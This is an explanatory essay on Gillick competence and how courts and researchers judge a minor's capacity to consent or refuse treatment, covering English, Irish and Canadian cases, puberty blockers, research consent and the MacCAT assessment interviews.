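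Sir Andrew McFarlane, the head of the family courts, rejected the presumption and dismissed both appeals. He said a judge should first establish the facts, above all the risk, treating the probability of an event separately from how bad it would be. The judge should then ask whether the court needs to act now or can fairly wait for a crisis. Finally, the judge should decide what is best for this young person, which mainly means weighing the preservation of life against personal autonomy. The minor's views count for more as she grows up, but until she turns 18, when the decision becomes entirely hers, the judge must assess her best interests objectively, even if she sincerely and thoughtfully disagrees.

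The order overriding F, a competent 17-year-old, was conditional. Doctors would use it only if he was already bleeding dangerously, so a low risk of death also meant a low risk that anyone would force blood on him. This weakens the objection that the risk was too remote to justify overriding him. A better objection is that the same reasoning would justify an order in almost any operation, since nearly all carry some risk of bleeding. The second step limits this a little, because a judge can decline to act where there would be time for a hearing later.

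McFarlane also strongly doubted a statement in the first order in F's case, that doctors could use their emergency powers overnight if the court did nothing. Doctors can act to save a patient who is unconscious or lacks capacity, but he did not think they could rely on that power for treatment that they had foreseen and a competent patient had refused. He did not decide the point. If he was right, a hospital must go to court before it can give such treatment to a competent minor when she and her parents both refuse.

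Minors can win at such hearings but rarely do. Also in 2021, the High Court approved a plan to operate on a young cancer patient, DV, without giving him blood even if he had a life-threatening haemorrhage. University Hospital Southampton's *Permission to refuse blood*, a legal update for doctors, calls the decision unusual. It cites DV's age, character and experience of cancer, his parents' views, the careful plans to limit blood loss and the difficulty of forcing him to come to hospital. The hospital and the family also presented the plan together. According to the update, courts can be expected to declare compulsory transfusion lawful in almost all cases where a hospital asks for it. DV's understanding surely helped him, but so did the hospital's willingness to operate without giving him blood.

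### Three patients in 2026

In *University College London Hospitals v GH*, decided in May 2026, the High Court considered the case of a 15-year-old girl whose leukaemia had returned. The hospital proposed CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells from the patient, alter them to attack the cancer and return them. GH had at times resisted further invasive treatment. Her mother had religious, cultural and personal reservations, according to Garden Court Chambers' *High Court rules decision to implement life-saving treatment plan* (2026). Shortly before the hearing, doctors explained new test results to GH and her mother, and both accepted that GH would die without the treatment. GH told her guardian that she very much wanted to live, and agreed to the treatment.

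The court therefore had no refusal to override, but Mr Justice Keehan still declared the treatment lawful and in GH's best interests. The hospital wanted a decision in place in case she changed her mind, and her mother wanted a baseline she could use if she later asked a judge to reconsider. Keehan thought it essential that nothing interrupt the treatment once it began. In Donaldson's terms, GH's consent was her doctors' first flak jacket and the declaration was a second, which would still protect them if she withdrew her consent. The judge also wrote her a letter explaining his reasons and endorsing her decision.

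A psychiatrist concluded that it was "not evident" that she "explicitly or obviously lacked" Gillick competence. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) objects that this effectively presumes a 15-year-old competent until someone shows otherwise, whereas the usual approach would have required evidence that she could make the decision. The report treats the case as one of many that suggest *Gillick* is "crumbling as a meaningful concept". The criticism seems fair, although a more exact finding would have changed little, because GH agreed and the court had the power to act regardless. Courts may well become less careful about assessing competence when it no longer affects the outcome.

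Ireland has its own law on consent, and its High Court reached opposite results for two teenagers within five months. The first was 16, 37 weeks pregnant and had told doctors that she would not accept blood under any circumstances. Her Jehovah's Witness parents supported her. On 13 February, Mr Justice Heslin authorised all appropriate treatment (The Irish Times, *Pregnant girl (16) can be given treatment despite religious objection*, 2026), with transfusion as a last resort. Her doctor believed that she could not truly weigh the information. She had told her court-appointed guardian that it would be easier for her if someone else made the decision (Irish Legal News, *High Court: Court authorises blood transfusion for 16-year-old pregnant Jehovah's Witness*). On that evidence, the court did not overrule a settled and competent refusal.

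The second was 17 and had declined treatment for stage 4 vaginal cancer. Tusla, the Irish child and family agency, went to court in May because it was worried about her welfare. She understood the side effects of conventional treatment and believed they outweighed any possible benefit. Echo Live's *Teen who declined cancer treatment has capacity to make decisions* (2026) reported in July that a psychiatrist had found she had capacity. Tusla then withdrew its application, and everyone involved, including the judge, David Barniville, agreed that no further court orders were needed.

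This is better understood as a case in which the state stopped objecting, so no judge had to weigh her refusal against her life, though headlines presented it as a ruling that she could decide for herself. The medical facts were also very different. A transfusion during childbirth takes hours and would probably save the patient, whereas treatment for cancer at that stage is long, harsh and much less certain to work. A competent 17-year-old who refused a simple and reliable cure might not have persuaded Tusla to withdraw.

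A court may let a minor's refusal stand for practical reasons, even when the minor does not understand what he is refusing. In an earlier Irish case, reported by O'Loughlin for the news site breakingnews.ie, a youth due to turn 18 the following year insisted that he did not have cancer, despite many explanations from doctors, and so would have failed any test of understanding. His mother asked the court to have him detained and treated. The judge refused because no secure unit in the country offered cancer treatment and he would not turn a hospital ward into a "quasi-prison".

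### The sliding scale in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada tried to connect maturity and outcome more systematically in *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009). A.C. was 14 years and 10 months old when she entered hospital in April 2006 with internal bleeding from Crohn's disease. She was a Jehovah's Witness and had signed a directive refusing blood. Psychiatrists reported that she understood why doctors might recommend a transfusion and what could happen if she refused one. When she bled again, child protection officials asked a court to authorize a transfusion. The judge assumed she had capacity and ordered the transfusion anyway. She received it and recovered, then challenged the law that had allowed it.

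Under Manitoba's statute, a court could authorise treatment that a patient of 16 or 17 refused only if she was unable to understand the relevant information or appreciate the consequences. For a patient under 16, it could authorise any treatment it thought was in her best interests. Competent 16-year-olds in Manitoba therefore had more power to refuse treatment than E and F had in England. A.C. argued that the constitution entitled her to the same chance as older patients to prove her maturity.

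She lost by six votes to one. Justice Abella, writing for four of the judges, upheld the statute by reinterpreting "best interests". Courts must give a young person's views more weight the more mature and independent her judgment is, and must examine that maturity more closely the graver the likely consequences of her choice. Judges should consider whether her views are stable and reflect her own core values, whether family or social ties limit her independence, and whether illness or emotional vulnerability affects her judgment. If the court is still convinced that she is mature enough, it should respect her decision, even if she is under 16.

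Under this approach, maturity affects how much the minor's view counts, while gravity affects how much evidence the judge needs before accepting that she is mature. Abella's scale reaches a point at which the minor decides for herself, but McFarlane's does not reach it before the age of 18, so an English judge can be completely convinced of a 17-year-old's competence and still overrule him. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a judge who wants to save a patient's life can usually find some reason to doubt that a 14-year-old's religious views are fully independent of her parents'.

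Justice Binnie, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had still not given A.C. what she was entitled to. The state may make decisions for children because they lack the judgment to make their own. In his view, once a particular child proves that she has that judgment, the justification is gone, even if most people would think her choice unwise. He would have struck down the rule so far as it prevented mature patients under 16 from deciding for themselves. His position is consistent, and A.C. was a sympathetic example because the trial judge had assumed her capacity and overruled her anyway. But it depends heavily on getting the finding of maturity right. Doctors and judges may have only hours to assess a frightened and very ill teenager, and if they wrongly decide that she is mature, she may die.

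### Does the asymmetry make sense?

Critics say that anyone who understands enough to accept a treatment understands enough to refuse it. The argument is strong because both choices involve the same information. A young patient could not properly agree to have her appendix out without knowing what might happen if she kept it. University Hospital Southampton's *overruling the capacitous refusal of blood* accepts that it is a "paradox" to recognise young people's capacity but deny them the right to refuse life-saving treatment, though it regards English law as settled.

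Defenders of the asymmetry reply that consent and refusal carry different risks. A minor can consent only to treatment that a doctor has already judged worth offering, but no professional has checked her refusal in this way. A mistaken refusal may also be impossible to correct. A 15-year-old cannot change her mind if the court defers to her and she dies, whereas if it overrules her and she lives, she can refuse the same treatment at 18.

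In *Re E* (1990), the High Court ordered transfusions for a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia. Cave and Cave recount that he relapsed at 18, refused the blood that was keeping him alive, and died believing that he had committed an ungodly act. Defenders of the ruling can point out that he lived for some years and made the final decision as an adult. Critics can say that his view never changed and that, for him, the transfusions could not be undone. Cave and Cave also cite evidence that adolescence can continue into the mid-twenties, and suggest that the law may have protected him too little at 18.

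The argument from risk justifies only a narrower rule, because some treatments that minors accept are dangerous or permanent, and many that they refuse would make little difference to their health. If risk and reversibility matter, a court should assess them directly rather than look at whether the patient consented or refused. English judges have moved some way towards this. ICLR's *O v P and another* (2024) records that the Court of Appeal, in a 2024 case about a 16-year-old, described the power to override consent "given or withheld" as very limited and well defined. In principle, then, a court can overrule a minor's consent as well as a refusal, but the cases in which judges have overruled competent minors are overwhelmingly about refusals that could kill them.

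The asymmetry also lets judges describe a minor's understanding accurately and give their real reasons for overruling her. If a competent minor's refusal were always final, a judge who could not bear to let a child die would be tempted to find her incompetent. The judge in *Re E* called the boy intelligent but held that he did not grasp the full implications of how he would die, a standard that many adults would fail. In a 2014 case that Cave and Cave discuss, a 17-year-old had refused treatment for an overdose, and the evidence about her capacity was thin and conflicting. Mr Justice Baker was not persuaded that she lacked capacity, but he could authorise the treatment either way.

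Competence therefore has two separate effects in these cases. When a minor wants treatment that a doctor is willing to give, competence lets her have it without her parents' agreement. When she refuses treatment, competence gives her views weight, but a court may decide that other considerations outweigh them. In F's case, Mrs Justice Judd accepted that he was competent and gave his refusal very great weight, but still authorised the transfusion. Anyone applying the *Gillick* test in another setting would need to decide which of these effects to adopt.

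## Does the test cover every treatment, and anything besides treatment?

*Gillick* was about contraception, but English judges have since applied the same test to abortion, blood transfusions and cancer treatment. In 2020 the High Court came close to making an exception for puberty blockers by saying at what ages it expected patients to be competent, but the Court of Appeal rejected this. In 2025 lawyers for a 14-year-old boy tried to extend the test to a decision about which country he should live in, and the Court of Appeal rejected that too.

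### Age expectations for puberty blockers

Puberty blockers are drugs that suppress the physical changes of puberty. Doctors in England used to prescribe them to some minors with gender dysphoria, a condition in which a strong desire to live as the other gender comes with significant distress. The Tavistock, an NHS trust in London, assessed patients and referred some to hospitals in London and Leeds, which decided whether to prescribe. The Court of Appeal noted in *Bell v Tavistock* (2021) that the trust and the hospitals each required consent from both the patient and her parents. A child who was not competent therefore could not get puberty blockers even if her parents wanted her to have them, whereas in *Gillick* competence allowed a girl to get the pill without her parents' agreement.

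The claimants were a former patient, who had started the drugs at 16 and later regretted her treatment, and the mother of a child on the waiting list. They argued that nobody under 18 could validly consent, so a court should have to approve every prescription. The High Court rejected that argument in December 2020 and found nothing unlawful in what the Tavistock or the hospitals were doing. But it also made a formal declaration of what a patient under 16 would have to understand, remember and weigh up:

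1. The immediate physical and psychological effects of puberty blockers.
2. The fact that the vast majority of patients who take them move on to cross-sex hormones, and so to much greater medical intervention.
3. The link between those hormones and later surgery, and what surgery would mean.
4. The real possibility that the hormones will cause infertility.
5. Their effect on sexual function.
6. The effect that starting treatment may have on relationships throughout life.
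7. The unknown physical consequences of puberty blockers.
8. The fact that the evidence for the treatment is still highly uncertain.

Much of this list concerns hormones, which doctors could prescribe only from around 16, and surgery, which was available only to adults. A 12-year-old who asked for puberty blockers therefore had to understand treatments she could not receive for years. The Tavistock and the hospitals argued that blockers were a separate, reversible treatment that a patient could stop at any time. The High Court replied that patients very rarely stopped, so a child had to understand the later treatments as well as the blockers.

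The High Court accepted that competence depends on the individual and that judges should not set the bar too high. A child needs only to understand an explanation in broad terms and simple language. But the court doubted that more explanation would help many patients with this treatment, because a child can know what infertility is without being able to judge how much it will matter to her as an adult. The judges thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone of 13 or under would ever be competent to consent, and were "very doubtful" about patients of 14 and 15. The statutory presumption of capacity applied at 16 and 17, but the judges suggested that doctors should go to court if in any doubt about the patient's long-term interests.

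These expectations resemble Tennessee's rule of sevens but have a better basis in one respect, because the judges tied the ages to what a patient must understand about this particular treatment.

In September 2021 the Court of Appeal set the declaration aside and held that the High Court should not have given its guidance about age. It read *Gillick* as holding that doctors are the ones who assess competence. It saw no real difference between puberty blockers and contraception, which had been just as controversial in the 1980s.

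The claimants pointed out that Lord Scarman had also listed things that a girl must understand. The Court of Appeal replied that the items on his list, such as her relationship with her parents, were subjects for a doctor to explore with her, whereas several items on the High Court's list were disputed claims presented as facts. One was that the "vast majority" of patients went on to hormones. The Tavistock's own evidence was that more than half did. The two sides also disagreed about the reason, which may have been that the clinic was good at selecting patients who would want hormones. A declaration turns such a claim into law, and it remains law even if the evidence changes. In theory, a patient who knew the research well enough to dispute "vast majority" could have failed the test for doing so.

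The Court of Appeal relied on Scarman's view that fixed age limits are a matter for Parliament rather than judges. The High Court had not been deciding about a specific child, so it was in no position to generalise about what children of different ages can understand. The appeal judges also worried that, because court applications take money and time, many patients would go without treatment even where the child, the parents and the doctors all agreed on it.

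None of this is a finding that 13-year-olds can usually understand the treatment. The Court of Appeal had no patient to assess either, and it told doctors to take great care over consent. A doctor may still expect very few 12-year-olds to be competent, as long as she assesses each one individually. The court trusted doctors to do this partly because they answer to regulators. It gave the example of a January 2021 inspection report that had criticised the Tavistock's gender service, including some of its work on obtaining consent. The report shows that regulators were checking, but also that specialists with long assessments and detailed procedures can fall short in obtaining consent.

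### When competence makes no difference

Later restrictions have left the dispute over puberty blockers with little practical effect. The NHS stopped routinely prescribing them to under-18s in March 2024, and in May the government temporarily banned private prescriptions for gender dysphoria. According to the UK government's *Ban on puberty blockers to be made indefinite on experts’ advice*, ministers extended that ban indefinitely in December 2024, with a review due in 2027. NHS patients already taking the drugs could continue, as could patients who needed them for other conditions.

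The government banned new private prescriptions of puberty blockers for under-18s with gender dysphoria after expert advice that prescribing them in this way posed an unacceptable safety risk. It did not need to decide what minors can understand. A 17-year-old who could explain every item on the High Court's list still could not get a new private prescription, because *Gillick* and the 1969 Act only let a minor accept treatment that a doctor is allowed to give.

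The government also planned a clinical trial, PATHWAYS. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to the outcome of a legal challenge* (2026) says the trial received a favourable opinion in November 2025. In the High Court's *R (Bayswater Support Group) v Health Research Authority* (2026), Mr Justice Chamberlain rejected a challenge to the regulators' decisions about it. But PATHWAYS tests a medicine, and the Health Research Authority's *HRA guidance on research involving children* explains that regulations forbid anyone under 16 to consent to such a trial. A parent or legal representative must consent for the child, however well the child understands the trial. The Court of Appeal's objection in *Bell* was to limits set by judges, so it does not apply to this limit, which is set by regulations.

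### *Re S* and decisions outside medicine

The boy in *Re S* was born in England to parents from Ghana. In March 2024, when he was 13, they took him to Ghana, supposedly to visit relatives, then flew home without him and kept his passport. They feared he was becoming involved with gangs in London. From Ghana, S found London solicitors who agreed to act on his instructions, and in September he asked the High Court to order his parents to bring him back. He used a procedure called wardship, in which the court takes over responsibility for a child and decides according to the child's welfare.

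Mr Justice Hayden refused in February 2025, although nobody disputed that S was Gillick competent. He found that S had been involved in crime and was at least on the edge of gang culture, and concluded that S would be at greater risk of harm in England than in Ghana.

The Court of Appeal heard the case that June. S's lawyers argued that a judge needs "clear and compelling reasons" to override the wishes of a Gillick-competent young person. His father's lawyers replied that *Gillick* is a decision about medical treatment. They said family lawyers had merely borrowed the name as shorthand for a child who has strong, rational views or can instruct a solicitor.

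Sir Andrew McFarlane, who had also decided the appeals of E and F, agreed with the father's lawyers. He held that *Gillick* legally affects only whether a young person can validly consent to medical treatment, and that its purpose is to give clarity to doctors who need that consent. In a case about where a boy should live, "Gillick competent" was only "a convenient label" for someone mature enough to form his own view. That maturity still mattered, because the Children Act 1989 requires courts to consider a child's wishes in light of the child's age and understanding. A mature boy's wishes are likely to carry more weight than a younger child's, sometimes significantly more, but they remain one factor among several, and a judge doesn't need an especially strong reason to decide against them.

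S's argument would have given him more protection than competent patients have. His view at 14 about where to live would have bound a court more tightly than F's refusal of a transfusion at 17, which would have been strange.

English judges had used the test outside medicine before. In 2017 Mr Justice Cobb used it, as a five-step checklist, to decide how a mother under 16 could consent to her baby's adoption. McFarlane distinguished that case because it was about whether the mother's consent was valid, whereas Hayden had to decide what was best for S. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Gillick is not a universal test*, a commentary on the ruling, suggests that some other decisions are also close to medical consent, such as agreeing to a confinement that would otherwise count as a deprivation of liberty, but that a change of name is much less close.

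The same commentary describes a consequence for the Mental Health Bill. In debates, the government had resisted including a test of children's decision-making because it thought *Gillick* applied so widely that a separate test for mental health might cause confusion elsewhere. That objection looks weaker if *Gillick* has no direct legal effect on many of the decisions involved, such as choosing a person to represent the patient's interests.

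S won his appeal for other reasons. Hayden had made a final decision before anyone had worked out where S could live in England, and had not properly assessed the harm of keeping him in Ghana. He also seemed not to have taken in what S was telling him. S wrote that he felt he was "living in hell", but Hayden described him as baulking at inconveniences such as power cuts. The account of S's wishes in the social services report came from a single WhatsApp call. Everyone had agreed that S was competent, but this had done little to get his views a proper hearing.

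Mrs Justice Theis reheard the case in October 2025, after the Court of Appeal sent it back. She had much better evidence about S. A social worker had spoken to him nine times, a psychologist had interviewed him four times, and she spoke to him herself by video link. She found that he was becoming more mature. She gave considerable weight to his wishes, which had not changed since his parents left him, and to the fact that he had found lawyers and brought the case himself. She also accepted that he had suffered real emotional harm and that staying would prolong it.

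She nevertheless decided that he should stay in Ghana, with the aim of returning after his GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. S had asked to come back in January 2026 or, failing that, in the summer. But only his parents could realistically look after him, and they opposed both dates, so Theis thought the arrangement would very probably break down. S also still denied the most serious findings about his behaviour, and a move would have interrupted his exam courses.

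The parents' opposition shows why the medical rule does not transfer easily to this kind of decision. While a competent 14-year-old who wants a treatment needs a doctor willing to give it, S needed parents willing to have him at home, however well he understood the decision.

### Consent to research

*Re S* caused a dispute among researchers, many of whom had assumed that the *Gillick* test also let under-16s agree to take part in studies. Michael Lewis (2025), a psychologist at Cardiff University, argued in *Gillick competence – researchers need to recalibrate* that under-16s cannot agree to this alone. Under the Children Act, he reasoned, people with parental responsibility make decisions for a child until 18. The two exceptions he recognised, section 8 of the 1969 Act for patients of 16 and 17 and *Gillick* for younger ones, both concern medical treatment. He concluded that neither covers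 research, because research is meant to produce general knowledge, while treatment is meant to benefit the patient.

On this argument, 16- and 17-year-olds cannot consent alone to research either, although under the British Psychological Society's ethics code their own consent is acceptable for low-risk studies. Lewis acknowledges that asking parents can keep teenagers out of studies on sexual health, mental health or identity, and he would like the law changed so that competent minors could consent for themselves.

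The Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethical review of health research, told researchers to keep following its existing guidance, noting that the judges in *Re S* had not mentioned research or made it unlawful to use the *Gillick* approach there. No statute in England governs a child's consent to research other than medicine trials, so ethics committees decide case by case, and the authority considers *Gillick* a helpful guide for them. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it relies on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which it reads as presuming that they can decide for themselves, including about research. Mental Capacity Law and Policy reads the Act more narrowly, as applying to people of 16 and over only where statute provides for it.

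The authority is right about *Re S*, and Lewis goes too far in treating a case about a 14-year-old's home as ending independent consent at 16 and 17. His claim that no research on children is low-risk also seems exaggerated. But he has found a real gap. If *Gillick* has no legal force outside treatment, a 15-year-old needs some other legal basis for consenting to a study without her parents, and the authority, which admits that the law is unclear, names none. An ethics committee can decide that relying on her agreement is ethical, but it cannot make that agreement legally sufficient.

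Scotland has put more of its rules into legislation. Under the Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991, people generally gain full legal capacity at 16, including the capacity to give legally effective consent. A younger patient can consent to a surgical, medical or dental procedure or treatment if the doctor attending them believes that they can understand its nature and possible consequences. This is close to the *Gillick* test, but the Act expressly leaves that judgment to the attending doctor. The Act has different rules for other decisions. For instance, a 12-year-old can make a will without anyone testing her understanding of it.

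Lewis and the authority disagree about Scotland. Lewis thinks the rule for under-16s extends to research, while the authority finds no Scottish provision on children's consent to research except in trials of medicines. For under-16s, the authority's reading fits the rule's wording better, since an interview or questionnaire is hardly a medical procedure. Lewis has the stronger case for 16- and 17-year-olds, because the Act's general rule is not confined to medicine.

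### Precedent and analogy

A higher court's decision is binding precedent for lower courts in the same legal system, but only in the reasoning the court needed to reach its result. In *Bell*, the Court of Appeal described the binding part of *Gillick* as the rule that doctors, not judges, decide whether someone under 16 has the capacity to consent to medical treatment. A ruling can also persuade a court that does not have to follow it, as *Gillick* generally does in Northern Ireland. McFarlane's remarks in *Re S* may be persuasive rather than binding, because he called them short observations, the parties had not fully argued the point at the hearing, and the appeal succeeded on other grounds. But the other two judges agreed with him, and a lower court would need a good reason to depart from those remarks.

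The Health Research Authority now applies *Gillick* to research by analogy. An analogy has no legal force of its own, so anyone relying on it has to show that the reasons for the rule in treatment also hold in research. The Authority's dispute with Lewis is largely about whether the analogy is enough to let researchers go ahead without a parent's consent.

For an AI assistant, *Gillick* can only be an analogy. No court has held that an assistant must defer to a young user who understands a decision, or that a company may leave out her parents because she understands it. Even when a 14-year-old asks about a medical treatment, the assistant doesn't need her consent to answer, as a doctor would before touching her. A company that cited *Gillick* as its authority would be applying the case more broadly than the Court of Appeal allowed in a dispute between a boy and his parents.

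*Re S* doesn't prevent a company from adopting an individual test as its own policy, within the laws that govern its service. McFarlane decided the effect of the Gillick label in court, and he expected judges to take a young person's maturity seriously without it. But the company would have to give reasons for its policy and address the point that English judges trusted a regulated profession to apply the test.

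## How is a young person's competence assessed, in person and online?

English law sets the standard a competent minor must meet but does not prescribe questions for assessing competence. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, advises them to check that a young patient can understand what a treatment is, why they propose it, and the possible consequences of having or not having it. She must also be able to retain this information, weigh it and communicate her decision. The doctor has to decide how to test these abilities.

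Most doctors judge a young patient's competence informally, by talking to them. *Capacity to consent* (2024), a review of research on gender-affirming care for young people, notes that clinicians do not routinely use standardized methods to assess capacity, even though *Bell* had shown that consent to such care can be challenged in court. Structured methods exist for both interviews and online forms, and researchers have tested some of them on children.

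### Five steps and four abilities

Mr Justice Cobb, in *Re S (Child as parent)* (2017), set out his five-step version of the *Gillick* test. This was a different S from the boy in Ghana, a girl under 16 with learning disabilities and an IQ of about 73. She had given birth about 12 weeks earlier, had never seen the baby, and wanted an adoption as soon as possible. For her consent to count, she had to be able to:

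1. Understand the nature and implications of the decision, and the process of carrying it out.
2. Understand the implications of not going ahead.
3. Retain the information long enough to make the decision.
4. Weigh up the information and reach a decision, with enough intelligence and maturity to do so.
5. Communicate the decision.

Cobb took much of this test from the Mental Capacity Act 2005, because he thought it illogical to apply a materially different test to a parent just before and just after her sixteenth birthday. Unlike the Act, his test does not presume that a girl under 16 has capacity, and an assessor who finds that she cannot decide need not attribute this to an impairment of her mind or brain. 39 Essex Chambers notes that the code of practice for the Mental Health Act uses essentially the same approach for children.

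The lawyers in the case accepted the five steps but disagreed about how much S had to understand. The baby's lawyer wanted her to understand everything on the official consent forms, including how parental responsibility is transferred at each stage and when a parent can apply to oppose the adoption. The local authority thought the "salient" facts were enough, and Cobb agreed. His list has nine items, including that the child will have new legal parents, that adoption is final, and that the mother will have no right to see the child. He required the fuller understanding only later, when a competent mother gives her consent. This makes the threshold more realistic than Lord Scarman's "fully" might suggest, but somebody must first decide which facts are salient. When the High Court tried to make a similar list for puberty blockers, it included disputed claims.

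S had already agreed to foster care for the baby. To make that decision, she needed to understand only that the baby would stay with someone the local authority chose, that she could change her mind, and that she could visit. A social worker explained this in simple language and S accurately repeated what she was agreeing to, so there was little dispute that she had been competent. This resembles teach-back, in which an assessor asks a person to explain information in her own words, but repetition is a weaker check because a person can repeat a sentence without understanding it.

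The adoption decision needed its own assessment. A psychologist had interviewed S before the birth and reported that she could understand her situation, her options and their consequences. Cobb found this of little help, because it described her abilities in general and did not test what she understood about adoption. He ordered a new assessment, to be done only after someone had taught her about adoption with simple words or visual aids, preferably over two or more short sessions. An assessor who skips this step may measure the quality of the explanation instead of her ability to understand. Cobb also thought that a decision as grave as adoption gave the adults a greater responsibility to make sure she understood and could weigh the information.

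Researchers usually divide competence slightly differently. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso, an American psychiatrist and psychologist, built their interviews around four abilities, which Hein, Troost and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing children’s competence to consent in research by a standardized tool*, took as the basis for a study of Dutch children:

- Understanding means grasping the information that the doctor or researcher has disclosed.
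- Appreciation means recognising how that information applies to one's own situation.
- Reasoning means comparing the options in the light of their consequences.
- Expressing a choice means being able to state a decision.

A patient can have one of these abilities and lack another. Suppose a 15-year-old with anorexia explains correctly that severe weight loss can stop the heart and that tube feeding would reduce the danger, but does not believe she is thin enough to be at risk. She understands the information but does not appreciate it. *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children’s decision-making competence?* describes a comparison in which adolescents with anorexia tended to have more trouble reasoning about treatment than healthy adolescents. Cobb's checklist has no separate step for appreciation, so an English assessor would have to notice this girl's difficulty when asking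 how she weighs the information.

Neither list deals directly with pressure from other people. A 14-year-old may understand an abortion, see what it would mean for her, compare the alternatives and state a clear choice, but be making that choice because her boyfriend insists on it. Her consent must also be voluntary, so the account of a Gillick assessment in *Confidentiality and treatment decisions of minor clients* includes the ability to manage fear and pressure from family and peers. Hein and colleagues say that children may be especially open to influence because they want the approval of parents and professionals or fear what will happen if they displease them.

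An assessor cannot establish by checking facts whether a young person is speaking freely. In S's case, the psychologist recorded that she was clear about her own views and that nobody had pressured her. Her father was present when she agreed to foster care, and he appears to have confirmed that she understood. A parent in the room can help confirm what a child understands, but also makes it harder to know whether the child would have said the same thing alone.

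### How the MacArthur interviews work

Appelbaum, Grisso and their colleagues developed two interviews for adults, many of whom had dementia, schizophrenia or other conditions that put their capacity in doubt. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is for patients considering a treatment, and the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) is for people deciding whether to join a study. Both are semi-structured, so the interviewer has set topics and questions but can follow up an unclear answer.

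The interviewer explains part of the information, asks the person to say what it means, and then moves on to the next part. Later questions deal with how the decision would affect the person, why she prefers one option, and what she has decided. In the MacCAT-CR, as Hein and colleagues describe it, the interviewer rates each answer and adds up four separate scores:

| Ability | Range of scores |
|---|---|
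| Understanding | 0 to 6 |
| Appreciation | 0 to 4 |
| Reasoning | 0 to 8 |
| Expressing a choice | 0 to 2 |

The original interview has no pass mark or overall total. An assessor may judge a person not competent because of a serious weakness in any one ability, even if the other scores are high. *Capacity to consent* gives the same ranges for understanding, appreciation and reasoning in the MacCAT-T, also without a pass mark. The scores therefore help structure a professional's judgment but don't replace it. The main practical difference is that an interviewer has to adapt the MacCAT-T to each patient's condition and treatment, whereas one version of the MacCAT-CR can be used with everyone considering the same study.

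Hein and colleagues adapted the MacCAT-CR for children by simplifying the language and replacing written cards with pictures of unfamiliar procedures, such as recording the brain's electrical activity. They told interviewers when and how to probe for a better answer. They also added questions about what the child's parents and friends would think if the child took part or declined, and scored whether the child could name any consequences for daily life or relationships. In a pilot, some six-year-olds did not understand the information and needed it repeated often.

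Their interview takes 15 to 20 minutes. An earlier adaptation took 35 to 60 minutes, depending on the child's answers and how often the interviewer had to repeat a question, according to *because I am something special*, a study of how minors understand clinical trials. A hospital can find that time for a child who is about to join a drug trial, but a family doctor with a full waiting room would struggle to.

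### The Dutch validation study

To test whether the MacCAT-CR interview works, researchers need to know which children are competent, and no independent measure of that exists. Hein and colleagues planned to use expert judgment instead. A researcher would have the normal consent conversation with the child on video and record whether the child seemed competent. Two experts, drawn from child psychiatry, psychology and medical ethics, would separately watch the video and judge the child's competence. If the three disagreed, they would discuss the case until they agreed. Other staff would give the child the MacCAT-CR within 48 hours.

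Hein, Troost and colleagues published the results in 2014 in *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)*. The 161 patients were aged 6 to 18, with a mean age of 10.6, and all were eligible for real studies in Dutch hospitals. According to *Key factors in children’s competence to consent to clinical research*, a later article on the same patients, these were ten randomized trials and three observational studies, in fields including cancer, lung disease and eye disease. Because the children were considering actual decisions, the study is more informative than one that asks healthy pupils about an imaginary illness.

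The experts judged 54 children incompetent, compared with 61 based on the interview results. These similar totals do not show whether both methods picked out the same children, so Hein and colleagues used the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The interview's value was 0.78, meaning that a randomly chosen child whom the experts judged competent would have a higher interview score than one they judged incompetent about 78% of the time.

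Hein and colleagues describe this accuracy as high. It is good for a psychological measure, but about 22% of such pairs come out in the wrong order, which would make it an uncomfortable basis for a final decision about one child. The experts also knew the four criteria on which the interview rests, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared definition of competence. Both methods could have missed any ability that definition leaves out.

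Age predicted the interview result very well, with an area under the curve of 0.90. The best single cut-off was 10.4 years. An age rule set there would have passed 81% of the children assessed as competent in the interview and refused 84% of the others. In this sample, the rule would have wrongly refused about 19 competent children and wrongly passed about 10 who lacked competence, misclassifying 18% of the children in total. Competence was unlikely below 9.6 years and probable above 11.2, so only children between those ages were hard to classify by age alone.

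These ages seem low given the English courts' doubts about patients of 13, but the decisions were different. The Dutch children were deciding whether to join a study that had already passed ethics review, usually with their parents beside them. Age was also a strong predictor partly because the sample covered such a wide range, and most 16-year-olds are clearly more competent than most six-year-olds. Knowing whether a patient is 13 or 15 would probably be much less help in judging competence.

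Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, recommended an age limit of 12, with consent from both the child and the parents until the child reaches majority. They would reserve individual assessments for children between 10 and 12 and for older ones in groups whose mental condition raises doubts. Although the team had just validated an individual test, they thought a fixed age was much easier to administer, and they accepted that it misclassifies some people on each side of the limit. Because they also recommended parental consent, their findings do not directly support letting a 12-year-old decide alone.

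The same article reports that intelligence was the next best predictor of competence after age, while experience of illness, gender, social background, and the risk or complexity of the study showed no clear relationship with it. Cobb's view that grave decisions call for more care can still hold even if children understand a dangerous study as well as a harmless one, because wrongly judging a child competent does more damage when the study is dangerous.

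### Later studies and disagreement between assessors

Hein and colleagues said their results needed replication. A later study, *Capacity to Consent to Research Among Adolescent-Parent Dyads in Rakai, Uganda* (2023), gave the MacCAT-CR to 80 adolescents and their parents or guardians. The 40 aged 10 to 14 scored an average of 28.8, compared with 32.4 for those aged 15 to 19. The younger group also scored three points lower than their own parents, while the older group's scores did not differ significantly from their parents' scores.

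This supports the view that competence for research rises during early adolescence, though it places the rise later than the Dutch study did. The comparison with parents is useful because adults are legally presumed competent, and a test that many of them fail would be too strict for teenagers. However, the study had no expert verdicts to compare with the scores, so it cannot show how many of the younger adolescents were incompetent. Most of them may have understood enough despite their lower average score.

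Evidence on treatment decisions is more limited. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children’s Competence to Consent*, a pilot of the MacCAT-T with children considering predictive genetic tests, found that raters agreed closely and their results were consistent with expert judgments. It recommended testing a larger sample before setting a pass mark, and studying harder cases, such as adolescents who refuse tube feeding or dialysis.

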